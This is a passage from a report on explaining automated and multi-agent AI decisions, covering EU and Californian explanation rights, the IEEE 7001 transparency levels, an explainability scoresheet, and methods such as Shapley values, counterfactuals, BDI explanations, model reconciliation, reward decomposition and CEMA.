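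None of the three articles applies to the self-driving car, because the Act leaves most requirements for cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Article 86 also excludes Annex III systems that are safety components in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system that recommends treatments and counts as a medical device is usually high-risk under the Act's product-safety rules instead of Annex III, so a patient could not rely on Article 86 either.

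Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not define the "main elements" of a decision or specify how much a deployer must reveal about the model. Article 13 requires instructions to describe a system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", and it sets no minimum for that ability. Articles 12 and 19 require high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help with detecting risks and monitoring the system, but the Act does not require them to record an agent's reasons or give applicants a right to see the logs.

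### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed Articles 13 and 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses.

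Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not postpone it. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is doubtful because it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. One could argue that the Annex III list is enough to identify these systems, or that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect.

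Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts the operators of every lending agent now in use, regardless of when Article 86 starts to apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For now, the GDPR gives someone refused a loan by an agent a much safer basis for demanding an explanation.

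### California's rules

The United States has no general right to an explanation, although lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. California comes closest to a rule that applies across sectors. In September 2025 it approved regulations covering businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

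The business must tell people before it uses the technology on them and usually must let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out in some cases, for example if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. On request, it must explain in plain language why it used the technology, how the technology processed the person's information to produce an output, and how the business used that output in its decision.

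This is close to what the CJEU requires, except that a California business can leave trade secrets out of its answer without first showing them to a regulator or court. The rules also protect loan applicants less than the word "lending" suggests. California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and that includes most of what a bank collects for a consumer loan. The regulations leave businesses to decide how much detail makes a system's logic understandable.

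### When several firms run the agents

These laws are easiest to apply when one company makes one decision. Suppose instead that a technology company's agent reads an applicant's payslips, a credit agency's agent estimates the risk, and the bank's agent refuses the loan. The applicant may not know that the other two companies exist.

The SCHUFA ruling makes the credit agency answerable if the bank draws strongly on its score. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, reads it as placing Article 22 duties on both the agency and the lender. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* likewise treats the ruling as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. The ruling's reach is less certain. A contributor to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was not obvious that a score could count as a decision,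 and that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders used the scores.

If the bank's agent combined the score with a dozen other signals and often lent to people with low scores, the credit agency might not be making a decision. The bank would still have to explain the refusal, but it might know nothing about how the agency had reached the score. The CJEU wanted to close this gap, but it could reopen whenever several agents each contribute a little to the outcome.

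It is harder to say whether the company that reads payslips owes the applicant an explanation. Its agent might ruin the application by recording a monthly salary as an annual one, but the CJEU ruled only on predictions about a person, and a salary figure is not a prediction. The Court's definition of a decision might still cover the figure, because it includes acts that can affect a person in many ways. If the company only processes payslips on the bank's instructions, the GDPR treats it as a processor, and the bank owes the applicant the explanation.

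Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and other components, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The amendment also postponed Article 25.

A bank can also become a provider by repurposing an existing system. If it uses a general-purpose assistant to assess creditworthiness, it takes on the provider's duties for that use. The original developer normally has to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the bank could have to provide explanations about a system whose developer has no duty under that article to help.

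Neither law requires anyone to combine the separate accounts into a single explanation of how one agent's error led another to refuse an application. An applicant may get accurate descriptions of the score from the agency and the lending rules from the bank, and still not learn that the score and the refusal both depended on a misread payslip.

### The IEEE's levels of transparency

Standards are meant to describe the explanation itself. IEEE 7001, the transparency standard described earlier, has a scale for end users that runs from 0 to 5. The table below gives the levels roughly as Winikoff and colleagues summarise them, and the right-hand column applies them to a self-driving car.

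| Level | What the user gets | What a passenger might get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency | Nothing |
| 1 | General information on how the system works, including any data it uses | A guide to when the car changes lanes |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | An app for exploring how the car behaves in traffic |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" questions about specific cases | An answer to "Why did you just move left?" |
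| 4 | Answers to "what if?" questions | An answer to "What would you do if the lorry sped up?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | A commentary that gives a nervous passenger more detail than a regular one |

Organisations can use the scale to specify a system before building it and to compare systems afterwards. But they must decide for themselves which level a system needs, and IEEE 7001 includes little about the quality of the answers. In the standard's own example of a medical diagnosis system, clinicians need interactive general information and answers to "why?" and "what if?" questions. Winikoff and colleagues object that this assessment does not cover how anyone would know that the answers reflect the system's real reasons. It also omits contrastive questions, the system's confidence, and what would have to change for the system to recommend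 something else.

Other checklists cover explanation in even less detail. The EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI has only two questions about it: whether developers explained the system's decisions to users, and whether they keep checking that users understand them.

### The explainability scoresheet

Winikoff and colleagues designed their scoresheet to fill in these details. Before using it, an assessor has to identify who needs explanations, why they need them and what could go wrong. Someone living with a care robot, for example, needs to know less about how it works than the agency that certifies it does.

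The sheet starts with basic information, such as whether the source code and training data are available and whether the assessor can talk to the developers and to trusted experts in the field. The next entry, veracity, covers whether the explanations match the system's actual reasoning. The assessor rates their reliability as low or high and records what the developers did to make them reliable. Explanations taken directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what it did and considered, usually rate high. Those built from a separate model need testing.

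One way to test an explanation is to look for another case that shares every fact it mentions but that the system decided differently. If a lending agent tells a rejected applicant that the reason was their debts, but it approved someone else with exactly the same debts, its explanation has left out whatever made the difference.

For the global explanation field, the assessor checks whether there is adequate information on how the system works and how well it works. Information on how well it works should cover performance, risks and limitations, such as a lending system being suitable only for salaried employees. If the system learned from data, the assessor also looks for information on where the data came from and how the developers prepared them.

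The remaining fields deal with local explanations:

- **Features:** whether explanations adapt to the person asking, allow follow-up questions, state how confident the system was and say how far they generalise. Salary might be the key factor in a refusal, for example, but only while other factors stay within a certain range.
- **Concepts:** what the explanations refer to, such as examples, input features, beliefs, events, goals, actions, preferences or values. If a travel assistant explains that it chose the bus because money was available and the bus was faster than walking, it is citing a belief and a preference.
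- **Question types:** which of the kinds of question described earlier the system can answer, and whether it can also answer questions about what it will do next.
- **Automation:** whether the system generates its explanations itself, helps a person to put them together, or only supplies material from which someone can do so by hand.

As a worked example, take a lending agent built on a language model that the bank rents from another company. The agent logs every document it opens and every figure it extracts. After it refuses an application, the same model writes a letter giving reasons and answers the applicant's questions in a chat. A completed sheet for this imaginary agent might look like this:

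| Field | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Basic information | The bank's developers and loan officers are available. The model's code and training data are not. |
| Veracity | Low. The model writes its reasons after the decision, and nobody checks them against the log. |
| Global explanation | The bank describes how the agent works, but not how often it misreads documents. |
| Local features | Explanations adapt to the applicant and allow follow-up questions. They don't state confidence or how far they generalise. |
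| Concepts | Features ("your debt ratio"), beliefs ("you earn €3,000 a year") and actions ("I requested two payslips") |
| Question types | All the questions about the past, plus "what if?" and "what would I need to change?" No questions about future actions, since the case is closed. |
| Automation | Full |

The agent does well on most of the sheet but fails on the field that matters most to the applicant. Winikoff and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked ChatGPT for travel recommendations. ChatGPT handled a wider range of questions than they had expected, but they did not know whether anyone had tried to make its explanations match its real reasons.

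The other systems they assessed did better. A simulated search-and-rescue system for drones, built around explicit goals and plans, answers questions automatically from logs of what it did, so its explanations are reliable. A service robot that plans tasks such as serving coffee also keeps a reliable log, but its developers have to turn the entries into explanations by hand. If the bank generated its letters from the lending agent's log, the letters would accurately report which figures the agent had used, but they might not show how the model had weighed them.

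Parts of a single system can also deserve different ratings. One taxi-scheduling system combined a planner that could support reliable explanations with a learned component that could not explain its decisions. Winikoff and colleagues suggest either marking which answers apply to which part or filling in a separate sheet for each part. Separate sheets would also suit the three companies involved in the loan, and would at least show the bank which agent's decisions it could not explain.

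Only its designers have tried the sheet, so it is unclear whether two independent assessors would fill it in the same way. It sets no pass mark, and a low or high rating gives little indication of how often explanations are wrong. It also has no field for the law or lending rule that a decision was supposed to follow, so an agent could get full marks for explaining a refusal that the bank had no right to make.

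## Methods for explaining a single agent's decision

Laws and standards describe what an explanation should contain, but developers still have to find a way to produce one. The best-known methods, feature attributions and counterfactuals, explain a single prediction, such as a credit score. Methods built specifically for agents draw on the agent's goals, plans or expected rewards. Which of these a developer can use depends on how the agent makes decisions.

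### Shapley values and LIME

One popular way to calculate a feature attribution comes from game theory. Shapley values, which date from 1953, divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. In a loan decision, the facts about the applicant take the place of the team members, and the model's probability of approval takes the place of the winnings. The Shapley value of feature i is

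φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the average probability of approval when the model knows only the features in S. To calculate it, developers keep those features at the applicant's values and average over the values that other people have for the rest. The second pair of brackets contains the difference that learning feature i makes. The fraction in the first pair weights these differences so that every order in which the model could learn the features counts equally.

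Suppose a model uses only income and debt, and the average probability of approval is 0.60. Knowing only this applicant's income makes it 0.50, knowing only their debt makes it 0.40, and knowing both makes it 0.20. The model could learn the two facts in either order:

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
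| Average | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The attributions are −0.15 for income and −0.25 for debt. They add up to −0.40, the whole gap between the average applicant and this one, and debt accounts for more of it. But these attributions are averages, so the interaction between income and debt isn't visible in them. This applicant's low income lowers the model's output by 0.10 by itself and by 0.20 when the model also takes the debt into account, so each problem increases the effect of the other.

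Calculating Shapley values exactly requires covering every subset of the features. Two features have 4 subsets, but 30 have more than a billion, so SHAP, a widely used method, estimates the values from a sample of the subsets. Saulières found 13 papers that use SHAP to explain the actions of reinforcement learning agents, including agents that control traffic lights and handle emergencies in power grids. In these papers, the features describe the state of the world instead of coming from an application form, and SHAP explains the agent's chosen action instead of a credit score.

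LIME, another attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of an application and records what the model does with each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and presents the sum's weights as the explanation. Lenders can turn weights like these into reasons for a refusal. But the weighted sum only approximates the model, and it can mislead where the model's output changes abruptly. If a model rejects everyone with a debt ratio above 40%, the weighted sum will make it look as if each extra percentage point hurts the application a little more.

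### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation comes from a search for the smallest change to the input that flips the decision. If f is the model, x the original application and x′ an altered one, the task is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where d measures how far apart the two applications are. Someone has to choose d, and the choice affects the advice. Suppose an applicant would get the loan with either €4,000 less debt or €600 more monthly income. If d simply counts euros, the change in income is smaller. If d instead compares each change with how much applicants typically differ, say €10,000 in debt and €1,000 in income, the distances are 0.4 and 0.6, and the search recommends paying off debt.

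Neither distance measures how hard a change would be for the applicant, so the smallest change may be difficult or impossible to make. Saulières describes a version by Karimi and colleagues (2021) that instead minimises the effort of the actions a person would have to take.

One way to explain an agent's decision is to find a similar state of the world in which the agent would have acted differently. Saulières found only five papers that do this. In one comparison, an agent playing the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* had moved right, and two methods each generated a screen on which it would have moved left. One method failed by erasing Ms. Pac-Man from the screen. The other moved her to a safe part of the maze on the left, which at least gives a viewer something to reason about.

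### Why an agent that plans needs more

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *TalkToAgent* that an agent's action may depend on its long-term consequences as well as the current state. For the self-driving car that moved left to pass a slow lorry, an attribution could show that the distance to the lorry counted heavily, and a counterfactual could show that the car would have stayed in its lane if the lorry had been 10 km/h faster. Both explanations could be correct, but neither mentions the airport or the four minutes the car expected to save. They would also fit a car that moved left to give a swerving lorry more room.

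*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) describes a household robot that is asked for a cold fizzy drink and heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The person may want to hear that their younger brother drank the cold one that morning, or that the robot is going to add ice. Scores for what the robot's camera shows now would cover neither explanation, because the first is about a past event and the second is about a later step in the plan.

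Developers could apply attribution or counterfactual search to every step of a task, but they would get a long series of unconnected explanations. Little research addresses this problem. Saulières counted 176 works that explain an agent's whole policy, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences of actions, and suspects that the field inherited this imbalance from work on classifiers.

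### Reading reasons off goals and beliefs

Some agents store their reasons in a form people can read. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it wants, and intentions are the desires it has decided to pursue. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the design to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. Sado and colleagues write that such an agent typically keeps a log of its past mental states and actions. When someone asks a question, an algorithm searches the log for the relevant beliefs and goals.

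Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how to choose them. The agent's options form a tree, with a goal at the top, alternative ways to achieve it below, and individual actions at the bottom. In his example, an agent wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, decent free coffee from Ann's office if Ann is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. Ann is out, but the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. It fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there.

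If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, the algorithm collects four kinds of fact:

- the goal that the action served, which was to get kitchen coffee;
- the conditions that made the action possible, which were that a staff card was available and that the agent had its own;
- the conditions that ruled out an alternative, which here was Ann's absence;
- the agent's preferences among the options that remained, which were its own card over a colleague's and kitchen coffee over shop coffee.

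The full explanation for going to the kitchen contains six facts. If someone asks, "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the algorithm drops every fact that would have been the same with either card. This leaves two facts, that the agent had its own card and that it prefers using that one. Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. When full explanations grew beyond about ten facts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length.

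Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Those who received shorter, contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who received full ones, but neither group trusted them significantly more than people who received no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident than people given none that the system had acted correctly.

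Contrastive explanations also depend on guessing which alternative the person has in mind. In one scenario, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation covered why it had not tossed the pancake instead, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation in that case, probably because tossing the pancake had not occurred to them. Winikoff recommends letting people state the alternative themselves.

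The method is generally faithful because the agent acts on the same tree that supplies the explanation. Its account of preferences is weaker because, unless designers add information about costs and benefits, the algorithm infers a preference when the agent does not take an available option. If the agent had picked between the two cards at random, the explanation would report a preference the agent did not have. The method also takes beliefs as given. It can report that a car believed there was a lorry ahead, but if that belief came from a neural network, explaining it would require a separate method such as SHAP.

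### Correcting a person's picture of the task

An agent that searches for the best plan can report that its plan was the best it found, but this will not satisfy someone who believes a better one exists. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car who thinks the lorry ahead is doing 80 km/h will see no point in overtaking it. If the car has measured the lorry's speed as 60 km/h, telling the passenger so may be enough to explain the decision.

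Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turn this idea into a search problem. The robot has a model of the task, M_R, which covers the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. The person has a different model, M_H. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan is the best available in its own model, but it puzzles the person if

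C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H)

Model reconciliation searches for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model, M_H, that produces a new model M′ in which the robot's plan π is optimal, meaning C(π, M′) = C*(M′). Every correction must match the robot's own model, so the robot cannot justify its plan by inventing facts.

For example, a warehouse-style robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. When asked to take a block to another location, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the danger expects a three-action plan without the tuck. The robot explains that moving requires a tucked arm. Once this requirement is added to the person's model of the robot, the three-action plan no longer works in that model, and the robot's four-action plan is the shortest that does.

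This explanation is as short as possible, but it can fail if the person learns more. The person still doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. If they later find out that the robot has to lower its torso before moving, its plan will seem to have a missing step. An explanation that also mentioned this effect of tucking would be longer but would avoid the problem. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish explanations that are merely complete from ones that later corrections cannot undermine.

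The method makes strong assumptions. The robot needs an accurate model of what the person believes, written in the same formal language as its own, and the person must be able to work out the best plan from the corrected facts. Several sets of corrections may also be equally short, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some of them more than others. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether a robot must have the best plan before it can explain it. No general procedure can find the best plan for systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a vehicle that switches between manoeuvres while its speed varies.

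*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model so that nobody has to write down everything the person believes. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why it can't do something, the system infers the user's assumptions from the question. It checks in turn whether the robot knows that type of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has located the object, and whether an unmet condition is blocking the action.

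The user can also correct the robot. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot updates its model. The original method lacks this option because it assumes the robot's model is correct and uses explanations only to change the person's mind. Such corrections work for facts about the current scene, but teaching the robot a new object or skill usually takes an expert.

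### Splitting up the expected reward

Agents trained by reinforcement learning often have no goals or plans in a readable form, only a value Q(s, a) for each action. Reward decomposition splits that value into parts with recognisable meanings:

Q(s, a) = Q_safety(s, a) + Q_time(s, a) + …

If the self-driving car can either brake behind the lorry or change lanes, the parts might look like this:

| Action | Safety | Time | Total |
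|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Change lanes | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| Difference | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The car changed lanes because the 2 points it gained on time outweighed the 1 point it lost on safety. A passenger can follow this reasoning and may object to it, which they couldn't do if they saw only the totals of 5 and 6. Saulières calls the bottom row a reward difference explanation and also describes a shorter version for cases with many components. If changing lanes also scored half a point more for comfort, the shorter version could leave comfort out, because the gain on time alone outweighs the loss on safety.

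The explanation depends on how engineers divided up the reward. If they never rewarded the car for being considerate to other drivers, the table can't include consideration, even though that may be all the driver behind cares about. The table also doesn't show why a point of time is worth as much as a point of safety. Answering that requires a justification of the engineers' decisions.

Recalculating the table's scores with different priorities may not predict how a car trained with those priorities would behave. If time counted for only a quarter as much, braking would score 7.25 and changing lanes 6.75, which suggests the car would brake. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026), which splits the value of footballers' actions into parts such as shot value and possession, warns against reading too much into this kind of calculation.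 The numbers come from a policy that developers trained with the original priorities. A car trained with the new ones would also drive differently later in the journey, which would change the 8 and the 7.

Kim and colleagues split the value by time as well, so that an operator can see when the agent expects each reward. Their formula is

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ ]

where k runs over the components, t over future time steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The agent in their experiments controls two pumps that supply four connected water tanks. Operators ask questions in ordinary language, and a group of language models passes each question to SHAP, reward decomposition or a counterfactual simulation, then writes up the result. They can also ask what would happen if the agent behaved more cautiously. The system chose the right tool for 96.7% of the questions,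 although this doesn't measure how accurate the written explanations were.

One system works on agents that developers have already trained. A language model rewrites the reward function as separate components, and a simulator predicts the rewards. This is convenient, but the agent did not use those predictions when it chose its action. If the simulator predicts heavy traffic but the agent had learned to expect an empty road, the explanation will give the wrong reason for the action.

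### Tracing causes and effects

Reward decomposition shows which rewards an agent was pursuing, but not how its action was supposed to bring them about. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with an action-influence model, a diagram of cause and effect in which each arrow corresponds to an action. In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, for example, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which allows a larger army, and a larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings.

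People draw a diagram by hand showing which variables affect which. While the agent trains, the system uses the agent's recorded experience to estimate how strong each effect is. To answer a "why" question, it gives only the first and last links in the chain from the action to the reward. To answer a "why not" question, it compares the current situation with one in which the other action would have been best. In an example from Madumal and colleagues, someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The agent had one depot, and a barracks would have been the better choice only once it had three. The system answers that the agent built the depot to have more supply depots, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

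They tested this on 120 people recruited online in the United States and divided evenly into four groups. All of them watched clips of an agent playing the game. One group received no explanations, another was told which variables each action was likely to increase, a third received simple causal explanations, and the fourth received detailed ones. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned none.

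| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Simple causal | 10.90 |

The simple causal explanations did significantly better than both no explanation and the list of relevant variables. The detailed ones did not, perhaps because the groups were small. The improvement was modest, since someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

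A more basic difficulty is that the diagram describes how the game works, but the agent learned its policy without using such a diagram. Madumal and colleagues tested how well the causal model matched the agent's behavior by using it to predict the agent's next action. Its predictions were correct up to 94.7% of the time in *StarCraft II*, but at most 72.1% in a Moon-landing simulation and 56.9% in one where a robot learns to walk. In those two simulations, a causal explanation could give a sensible reason for taking an action without being the reason the agent took it.

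Drawing the diagram by hand is also a burden, and the *StarCraft II* version had only nine variables and four actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents a method that learns the diagram from the agent's experience instead. The method fits one equation for each pair of variable and action, so a diagram of that size would need 36 equations.

### Summarising a whole policy

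Someone deciding whether to ride in a self-driving car at all needs a global explanation. One way to provide it is to show the car in a few well-chosen situations. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm by Amir and Amir (2018) that Saulières describes, selects those in which the choice of action matters most. A common measure of importance is the gap between the values of the best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

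Behind the lorry, the car's options are worth 6 and 5, so the gap is only 1. At a red light, stopping might be worth 9 and driving on −50, a gap of 59. The summary would therefore show the red light, with the moments before and after it for context. A later selection step can remove near-duplicates so that the viewer doesn't see ten similar red-light scenes.

These clips show what the agent does but not why. Their selection also depends on the agent's own value estimates. If a car has never learned that cyclists are dangerous, it will give similar values to passing them closely and passing them widely. Because the gap between those values is small, the summary may leave out the situation that a future passenger most needs to see.

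Another approach is to train a simple model, usually a decision tree, to imitate the agent. People can then follow the branches from a situation to an action. Saulières found 17 papers that use trees this way. But a tree that matches the agent's action 95% of the time is wrong the other 5%, and even when the actions match, the branches may not reflect how the agent chose it. Saulières found another 54 works that avoid this problem by making the agent's own policy readable from the start, for example as a set of rules.

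### Which methods are still in use

Researchers were still developing most of these methods in 2025 and 2026. They extended BDI explanations to give contrastive answers, implemented model reconciliation on a working wheelchair robot, and applied reward decomposition to process control and football analysis. Language models can now also call SHAP and counterfactual simulation as tools. These are all research projects, so they don't show how often companies use the methods in products.

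Research on action-influence models seems to have slowed. Saulières's survey, which covers papers up to 2024, lists five works that explain actions with causal models, the latest from 2023. Research on policy summaries continued into 2024.

Language models have become a common way to present explanations to people. They make the output of older methods easier to read, but they can also introduce errors, for example by turning a correct table of rewards into a misleading paragraph.

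### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in what they need, which questions they answer and how they can go wrong:

| Method | What it needs | Questions it answers | When it can miss the real cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and LIME | Permission to run the model on altered inputs | Which inputs moved this choice? | The cause lies in an earlier step or an expected result, or the altered inputs are unrealistic |
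| Counterfactual search | Permission to run the model on altered inputs | What would have changed this choice? | Many changes would have worked, and the smallest has little to do with the agent's aim |
| BDI explanation | The agent's goals, plans and log | Why? Why this and not that? | The agent chose at random, or a neural network supplied a false belief |
| Model reconciliation | The planner's model and an estimate of the person's | Why this plan and not the one I expected? | The corrections satisfy the person but leave out other facts that shaped the plan |
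| Reward decomposition | The reward function and a value for each part | What did the agent gain and give up? | A separate process estimates the parts after training |
| Action-influence model | A causal diagram and training records | Why? Why not? | The diagram is wrong, or the agent's policy doesn't follow it |
| Policy summary | The agent's values and recordings of its behaviour | How does it behave in general? | It shows behaviour without causes and can omit dangers the agent underrates |

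As Winikoff and colleagues argue in their scoresheet, an explanation is most likely to be faithful if it comes directly from what the agent used to decide. This favours BDI explanations, model reconciliation, and reward decomposition in agents that choose actions by adding up the separate parts of the reward. These methods can still faithfully report a mistake, such as a car's belief that a parked lorry is moving.

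There is less evidence on which method to choose when several would work. Of the 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning that Saulières examined, only 55 compared their explanations with another method's. The choice is also harder when the decision depends on other drivers or agents, because an explanation may then require simulating how they would have responded.

The lending agent is especially hard to explain because it runs on a language model and so usually has no tree of goals, planner's model or table of expected rewards for a method to read. The bank can run attribution or counterfactual tests on it from outside and keep a log of the documents it opened. The agent also writes a chain of thought, which may not match what led it to refuse the loan, even though it looks like a ready-made explanation.

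## Explaining decisions that depend on several agents

When a self-driving car moves left because the lorry ahead is slowing down, the lorry driver's behaviour is part of the explanation. People ask three kinds of question about decisions that involve several agents. A passenger may ask why the car changed lanes. A driver stuck at a junction may ask how ten cars blocked it when each was driving sensibly. Someone sharing a taxi may ask why the app put the other passenger's stop first.

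A passenger's question about a self-driving car concerns one agent among others, so the explanation has to show how the car would have acted if the other drivers had behaved differently. A blocked junction results from the actions of the whole group, and possibly no agent chose it. A taxi app balances several people's preferences, so its customers can't judge a decision without learning something about what the other passenger wanted, which may be private.

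### Replaying the traffic

Action-influence models, which explain an agent's strategy in *StarCraft II*, use a fixed diagram of cause and effect. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that such diagrams are impractical in traffic, where every vehicle adds variables and the relations between them keep changing. Their method, CEMA, needs only a model that can simulate how the traffic might develop. It works in three steps:

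1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates many alternative worlds from that moment. In each one it picks goals and routes for the other vehicles at random, using the self-driving car's own predictions, and the car responds. The car changes lanes in some of these worlds but not in others.
3. It ranks possible causes by how strongly they go together with the lane change across the simulated worlds.

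Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation, teleological and mechanistic. A teleological explanation gives the agent's purpose, such as a car changing lanes to arrive sooner. A mechanistic explanation gives the actions of other agents that led to the decision, such as another vehicle slowing down in front of the car. Both can be true of the same lane change.

Here is an invented example with ten simulated worlds:

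| What the car ahead does | Worlds | Worlds in which the agent changes lanes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Keeps its speed | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

The rates differ by 0.6, so the explanation by others' actions is that the car ahead slowed down. The agent changes lanes in five of the ten worlds. Its journey takes 20 seconds on average in those five and 26 seconds in the other five, so the explanation by goal is that changing lanes saves time.

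CEMA calculates the differences in time, comfort and safety in this way, but it ranks other vehicles' actions with logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Unlike the table, a regression can handle many features at once. Features with larger weights rank higher as causes. If slowing down were the only feature in the example, its weight would be ln 16, or about 2.8, because the odds of a lane change are 4 to 1 when the car ahead slows and 1 to 4 when it doesn't.

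Both rankings are based on correlations. In the example, the car ahead slowed down in four of the five worlds with a lane change, but in only one of the five without. The 6-second difference therefore mixes the effect of changing lanes with the effect of the traffic. A true experiment would have made the agent change lanes at random.

CEMA also separates what happened before a lane change from what happened during it. In one test scenario, the self-driving car changes lanes when another car cuts in front of it and then slows down to turn right. CEMA identifies the cutting in as an earlier cause and the slowing down as a later one. If the passenger keeps asking why, CEMA explains that changing lanes will shorten the trip, then that the other car will be slower, and then that this is because it is about to turn. In another scenario, the self-driving car joins a main road without giving way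 because a driver has stopped to let it in. CEMA reports that the self-driving car would have given way if that driver had kept going.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four driving scenarios, with 100 simulated worlds for each question. The causes it found matched explanations by experts, but this was not an independent check because the experts had designed the car's planning system and two of them had also worked on CEMA. The team then added vehicles, up to 20 in the largest scenario. CEMA still identified the original causes there, even though most of the scenario's 180 features had no influence on the car. The rankings of causes also changed little when the predictions about other drivers became more random.

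Two surveys then compared CEMA's explanations with ones written by ordinary people. In the first, 54 participants watched animations of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 participants rated a mix of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, which was not a significant difference.

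Half of the 200 participants answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before rating the explanations, and half answered afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group (standard error 0.05), compared with an estimated starting level of 1.53. The effect is small and can't be attributed to CEMA alone, because everyone had seen explanations from both sources. Trust also remained low. Several participants commented that they would prefer the car to drive more cautiously, which is an objection to its decisions rather than its explanations.

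### Letting a language model question the simulator

CEMA samples its alternative worlds at random. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a method in which a language model chooses them. The model receives the user's question and a description of what happened. It can then ask the simulator what would have happened if a vehicle had acted differently (a "what if" query) or had not been there (a "remove" query). It can also add a vehicle or look up what one was doing at a given moment. After each query, the simulator returns the result as text and the model drafts an explanation. The model can repeat this for up to ten rounds, but most models stopped sooner.

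In the scenario where a car cuts in, one model used the simulator first to prevent that car from merging and then to remove it. The self-driving car stayed in its lane both times, so the model concluded that the self-driving car had changed lanes to avoid that car.

A test like this is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the model alters one vehicle and the rest of the scene starts out the same. But it can miss a cause when either of two vehicles would have been enough to prompt the decision. If two slow lorries are driving one behind the other, removing just one still leaves the car with a reason to overtake, so neither lorry seems to matter. The model would have to remove both to show their effect.

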